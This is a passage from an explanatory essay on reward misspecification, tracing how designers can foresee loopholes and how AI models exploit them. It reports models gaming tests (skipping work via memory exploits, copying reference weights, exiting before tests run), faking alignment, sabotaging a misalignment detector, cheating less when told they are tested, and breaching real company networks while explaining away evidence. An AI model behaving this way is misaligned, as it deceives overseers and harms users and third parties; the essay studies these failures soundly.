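Five of the nine flawed reward functions led to worse results by the true measure, and in four of those cases the results worsened suddenly as the networks grew. The flawed reward usually rose and fell with the true one, so a designer who compared the two on ordinary behaviour would have been reassured. But Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often flaws that designers make by accident do harm.

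A flaw can also stay hidden because the task is easy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, like a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". In seven of 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in difficulty, the model learned to exploit the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On hard problems the model rarely earns a reward by solving the problem, so a trick that works stands out. In the grid study, the easy layouts also hid many of the faulty reward functions.

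Lyu and colleagues could also say in advance which trick the model would exploit first. They measured how often the untrained model produced each trick and how often the judge accepted it, and multiplied the two. If the model gives $N$ answers per training step, produces a trick with probability $p$, and the judge accepts it with probability $a$, the expected number of rewards for that trick per step is

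$$N\,p\,a$$

Suppose there are 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 3% of answers and works half the time earns about 3.8 rewards, while one that appears in 1% and works 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The first trick should win, even though the second fools the judge more reliably. Exploits appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs, and this calculation picked the right trick in all 12. Choosing the trick with the highest success rate was right in only six.

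This is unusually good evidence of foresight because the researchers recorded their predictions before training. But they chose among 14 tricks that other researchers had already discovered, so a designer could use their method to rank known dangers but not to discover a new one. They also had to teach the model to use the tricks, because it hardly ever did so by itself, and their method didn't predict which tricks would take over later in training.

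### Help for people who write reward functions

Researchers have begun to build tools that make faulty reward functions easier to notice. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), a program looks for situations in which the current reward function may fail and shows them to the designer during development. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new situations more quickly. Such a tool might have shown P23 the layout with the food and water in opposite corners.

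Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned comparisons like the crash and the parked car into a score. An expert ranks several outcomes, the reward function ranks the same outcomes by their totals, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree. If there are no ties, and $P$ pairs of outcomes are in the same order in both rankings while $Q$ pairs are not, the score is

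$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

In their example, a safe drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes once in ten earns 4 points on average, more than the parked car, but most people would rather leave it parked. Counting this risky car as a fourth outcome, there are six pairs to compare. The points put five pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so the score is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$, where 1 is perfect.

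They tested the score on 11 practitioners, using the grid with food and water. Participants chose which of two reward functions would produce the better creature. Given only the reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 example runs, they were right 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. With the score, they were right at least 93% of the time. But choosing between two reward functions is easier than writing one, and the score requires someone to rank the examples first.

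In a second experiment, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight numbers in the reward function for a simulated moon lander. Programs trained with the reward functions of the six who saw the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not. With such small groups, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The work was slow even with the score, since participants who saw it adjusted their numbers 44 times on average.

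Other tools help designers with the earlier steps. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a procedure in which designers start from the outcomes people want, choose terms to measure them, and only then set the size of each term. This is meant to keep them from rewarding intermediate behaviour, the mistake most of the grid participants made.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, go further and learn the numbers from comparisons of imaginary outcomes, without any trial runs. For pandemic rules, one question might be whether a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases is better than milder rules with more. The resulting reward functions matched the intended aims better than ones that a language model wrote directly. Even a very detailed description of the aims often didn't help the language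 model write a better one. However, formulas and language models made the comparisons, so the method still needs to be tested with people.

Language models can also write a reward function, train a system with it, look at the results and try again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods of this kind on simulated robots. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped. Some robots got high scores through bad behavior. One was supposed to scratch a patient's itch but pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

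The standard scores for two of the tasks, walking and crawling, were open to exploits. The researchers showed this by writing simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place and scored about as well as the trained robots. In a small check, two of the researchers also watched recordings of the robots and found that an AI judge had been scoring some in which the camera angle hid whether the robot had done the task.

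## Coding models that cheat on tests, 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and simulated evolution to write faster software for graphics chips. Sakana had plenty of precedents to learn from. GenProg had also used simulated evolution, and the story of it deleting the files that held the correct answers had been in print for seven years. The circling boat was even better known. But unlike the programs that controlled the boat and the bicycle, a language model can describe in plain English what its user wants.

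### Fast programs that skipped the work

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing kernels. Sakana's system took operations written in PyTorch, a standard AI library, and looked for kernels that did the same job faster. Sakana said it had found kernels as much as 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's, according to Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's post about the boat.

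Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speed-ups. In a statement copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana then credited readers such as the Twitter user main_horse with discovering that the system had cheated. The system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana also admitted the system might still be cheating.

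Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a set of kernel-writing tasks, describes a probably similar exploit. A test typically computes the right answer with trusted code, runs the new kernel, and compares the two results. If the test has released the memory holding the right answer, the chip may assign that memory to the new kernel for its output. A kernel that does nothing then leaves the right answer in place, passes the comparison, and runs extremely fast.

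A language model might write such a kernel without anything like an intention to cheat. If a bug stops the kernel from running, a search that keeps the fastest candidates would select it.

Sakana could hardly have been expected to predict how a chip would reuse its memory, but the general danger that a program might pass without doing the work was foreseeable. In 2013 Weimer had suggested an easy precaution, asking whether an empty program would pass a test. Submitting an empty kernel on purpose might have exposed the flaw in minutes.

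Arithmetic could also have raised the alarm, as it could have for Feldt's aircraft brake. Suppose that a kernel has to read 3 gigabytes of data and the chip can read at most 3 terabytes per second. The kernel then needs at least

$$\frac{3\times10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{3\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 1\ \text{millisecond}$$

If PyTorch takes 2 milliseconds and reading the data alone takes 1 millisecond, no correct kernel can be more than twice as fast. A kernel that appeared to be 100 times faster would have finished in 0.02 milliseconds, enough time to read only 2% of the data. The Stanford group now recommends checking whether a claimed speed makes sense.

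Sakana's mistake was worse than OpenAI's with the boat, mainly because Sakana published its false scores as an achievement, while OpenAI watched its program play and published the circling as a warning. In Sakana's defence, a kernel is much harder to watch than a boat, and the company admitted the error quickly.

Other developers soon took more care. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on a language model trained to write kernels, reported in July that cheating was common. For example, the model sometimes copied the reference program instead of writing a kernel. Its developers studied these failures and added strict automatic checks. After July, a developer of kernel-writing systems could no longer say that nobody used such checks, though this doesn't prove that they were normal in February.

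### What METR found in 2025

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models, reported that some of them often cheated on its tasks. The rate depended heavily on the kind of task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) gives METR's figures as 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a general set of tasks, and over 30% on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems.

In one RE-Bench task, the model has to speed up a script that trains another AI model. The trained model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, must stay close to those of a reference model. The reference model is on the same computer, so the quickest solution is to copy it and skip the training. METR saw cheating in almost all runs of this task.

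A designer could have found this loophole in advance by asking what would happen if the script did no training. A script that only copied the reference would match it perfectly and take almost no time. But the flaw did little damage, because RE-Bench exists to show what models can do and METR examined the runs before interpreting the scores.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes the cheating to misalignment, meaning that the models' aims differed from their users'. It says the models were "aware that this cheating behavior is not in line with user intentions" and cheated anyway, which is a stronger claim than anyone could make about the boat.

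Telling the models not to cheat had little effect. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project by a software engineer, reports that METR tried several changes to its instructions and none helped much. The engineer gave the script task to OpenAI's model o3 ten times, and an AI judge found cheating in all ten runs. Adding a sentence ruling out copying the reference model made no difference, nor did a long, carefully organised version of the instructions.

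A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced o3's cheating to three runs in ten. A drop that large would be very unlikely if the warning had no effect, although the engineer had tried other wordings first, which makes a chance result more likely. A friendly request worded like a message from a colleague brought the cheating back. If o3 had misunderstood the task, as the engineer had suspected, clearer instructions should have helped.

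Even rare cheating matters when a developer runs a model many times. If a share $p$ of runs contains cheating, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such run among $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At the RE-Bench rate of 30%, ten runs are 97% likely to include at least one with cheating. At the HCAST rate of 0.7%, it takes about 100 runs to have an even chance of including one. Cheating also tends to score well, so a developer who keeps only the best run is likely to keep one that cheated. Anyone who uses a language model in an evolutionary search, as Sakana did, faces this risk.

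### Expected cheating and unexpected sabotage

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study in November 2025 of what cheating during training does to a model. The researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real training environments. (An environment is a set of tasks together with the program that scores them.)

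The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also misbehaved in ways they did not expect. According to the abstract, which thezvi quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its trainers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the study's own code, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

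Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the model's safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the last method, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Strict warnings against cheating produced the most misalignment, as The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* explains. The proposed reason is that a model rewarded for cheating learns to do forbidden things in general only when the cheating was forbidden.

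(These instructions applied during training. METR's experiments were on finished models, where a warning can at worst fail to work in that run and cannot change what the model has learned.)

Some other plausible fixes failed. Removing the examples of cheating from the training data did not help. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but not when it worked on software.

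In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with a different model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told the model about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. Only the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on other evaluations. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment about as low as in models that never cheated.

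Jose and Stastny then tried to achieve the same thing before the training, by having the model read about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's answers suggested that it had accepted this view, and it defended it in debate, so a designer who relied on what the model said about cheating would have thought the repair had worked. But after the model learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, while the other model's five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

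The abstract calls the wider effects surprising, but thezvi did not find them so and doubts that the researchers did. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had shown that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. As thezvi puts it, "There is a reason they tested this hypothesis." That is a fair point, because researchers don't usually test for sabotage unless they consider it possible. But thezvi wrote after the results were known, when they were bound to seem more predictable.

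Later attempts to reproduce the study also suggest that its result was far from certain. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned. Another replication, cited by Jose and Stastny, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In November 2025, the wider effects probably seemed a real possibility to specialists but surprised most other developers. Since then, any company that trains models has had reason to consider them.

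### Rates of cheating in 2026

Models have kept cheating despite the publicity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested the leading models in eight settings, some unrelated to programming, and found that all of them exploited flaws in their instructions. xAI's Grok 4 did so at some of the highest rates.

Companies now measure the problem themselves and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview that compared it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks with no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, gives these rates:

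| Impossible task | Model | Cheated with ordinary instructions | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and menus | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's screen and menus | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less and responded better to instructions. Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the screen tasks when told not to, though that may have been chance.

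Models also cheat on tasks that have an honest solution, not just on impossible tasks, which they can pass only by cheating. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* found cheating on realistic tasks that asked models to make software faster. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used machine learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 71.1%.

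*BAITBENCH* also examined what the models wrote in 681 runs that two AI judges had classified as cheating. In 291 of them (43%), the model identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113 (17%), it questioned whether the method was valid but used it anyway. The remaining runs contained only vaguer remarks, no sign of awareness, or no usable text. METR's description of models that cheat despite knowing better therefore fits some of these runs well, but in many others the model may have considered the shortcut legitimate.

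These percentages depend on how many loopholes a test contains and how easy they are to find, so they don't estimate how often models cheat in everyday work. *Every Model Cheats* describes the Reward Hacking Benchmark, on which the newest Claude model tested never cheated and the highest reported rate was 13.9%, for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Making the test environment more secure removed 87.7% of the exploits, so a designer still has a large influence on the result, even when the model is inclined to cheat.

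The most recent figures are also the hardest to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests from November in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But in one environment, adding a line saying that this was a test of behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

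If a model cheats less when the instructions mention a test, a low cheating score on a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Ofria's digital organisms posed the same problem. Fable 5.2's work was also hard to check. The author at first thought the automatic graders had wrongly flagged it, because its explanations sounded honest, but its code used different numbers from the ones it had described. The author calls the findings very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work.

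### What a known precedent changes

Developers can no longer credibly claim to be surprised when a model passes a test without doing the work. This kind of exploit appears in research papers, system cards and the press. NIST, the US standards agency, says that evaluators increasingly need to think about loopholes. A defence based on the limits of scientific knowledge would fail for the same reason, at least where ordinary checks would have revealed the flaw.

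In the Hand formula, a precedent raises the probability of harm that a reasonable designer would assume. It also lowers the burden of precautions, because somebody else has already worked out what to check. Kevin's developers had to study their model's failures to write their checks, but the next team can start from a published list.

Precedents also make hindsight less of a problem. A critic of a 2026 coding test can point to a document that was available before the test began, while a critic of the 1998 bicycle has to imagine what its designer might have thought of. The critic should still ask how closely the document matches the case. GenProg is a close precedent for Sakana because both systems searched for programs that passed tests. The bicycle is a weak precedent because someone who knew that it went in circles might still not suspect an exploit involving a chip's memory.

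However, a flawed test explains less about these models than a flawed score did about the boat. The boat's program had only its score to go on, so the way the score worked explains most of what it did. A language model has also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and it can often state that the user does not want it to copy the reference answer. A full explanation has to include why that information did not prevent the cheating. Correcting the test would remove one opportunity to cheat without changing how the model behaves when it finds another.

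One reply is that training rewarded the cheating, and that people chose the training. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at a problem with incorrect tests, so that no honest solution can pass. Seven attempts are honest and score 0. The eighth ends the program before the tests run and scores 1. Jose and Stastny used a common training method that compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average reward $\bar r$ of the group:

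$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

The average is 1/8, so the cheating attempt gets $1-0.125=0.875$ and each honest attempt gets $-0.125$. The method also rescales these numbers, which doesn't change their signs. Training makes behaviour with a positive number more likely and behaviour with a negative number less likely. The model therefore learns to cheat even if it can describe what the user wanted, because the reward doesn't depend on that. If all eight attempts had been honest, each would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from them.

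A designer can do this sum before training begins, so choosing to train on tasks that a model can pass only by cheating is a foreseeable mistake. However, finding those tasks among thousands is much harder than doing the sum.

Some direct evidence suggests that training affects how often models cheat. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases on the Reward Hacking Benchmark, while R1-Zero, a related model that DeepSeek had trained further by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this comparison only suggestive because it involves a single model family.

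In a more deliberate experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a Claude model on 80 real environments where they knew cheating was possible. The trained model was willing to take harmful actions to get a high score. In a simplified simulation of a cyberattack, it attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did so. Qi, Wright and colleagues report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that the model never made unauthorised attacks before this training.

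Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that a company can foresee reward exploits and still fail to prevent them. Anthropic had been building tools to detect cheating in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed only late in training that the model tended to cheat. In February 2026 it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward exploits. By spring it was producing new environments faster than it could check them, so in April it stopped all changes for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of its environments, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

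On this evidence, it would be unfair to say Anthropic ignored the problem. But it decided how quickly to add environments, and a company that knows its checks are falling behind can slow down before a freeze becomes necessary. The account is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the checks should have been better. Qi and colleagues, who also work at the company, say that reward exploits are very hard to eliminate from training on this scale, and that eliminating them will get harder as models improve.

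The reply about training has a limit, though, because the reward in the November 2025 study explains why the model cheated but not how it behaved in other situations. The tests rewarded cheating whether the instructions forbade or allowed it, and the model learned to cheat either way. But the instructions strongly affected whether it also learned to deceive and sabotage. That behavior also depended on what the model had learned from human writing about cheating, which no designer wrote into the reward function.

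### Claude models in real computer systems

The same mixture of causes appeared in a more serious setting in 2026, when Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, which required a model to find a piece of secret information in a fictional network. In the instructions, the models were told that there was no internet access, but not which systems they were allowed to enter. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

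Anthropic at first mostly blamed the people who had set up the tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The instructions implied that everything the models found was part of the exercise, and the models had apparently acted on that assumption.

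Anthropic changed its assessment in September after a closer investigation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* judges the models' behaviour misaligned because the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Mythos 5's behaviour did not meaningfully change when the researchers altered the record to make a simulation less plausible, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

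Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. An internal research model instead stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, but it usually carried on when the researchers reran that part of the test. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task.

The human error was ordinary and easy to guard against. Somebody could have checked the internet connection before each test, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The models' behaviour was harder to anticipate in detail. Anthropic had seen milder forms of it before, but had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no permitted solution. It has since added such a test. Anthropic could not find a single cause in training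 for the way Mythos 5 explained away the evidence, though it suspects that learned cheating is the main reason some Claude models try to leave their test environments more often than others.
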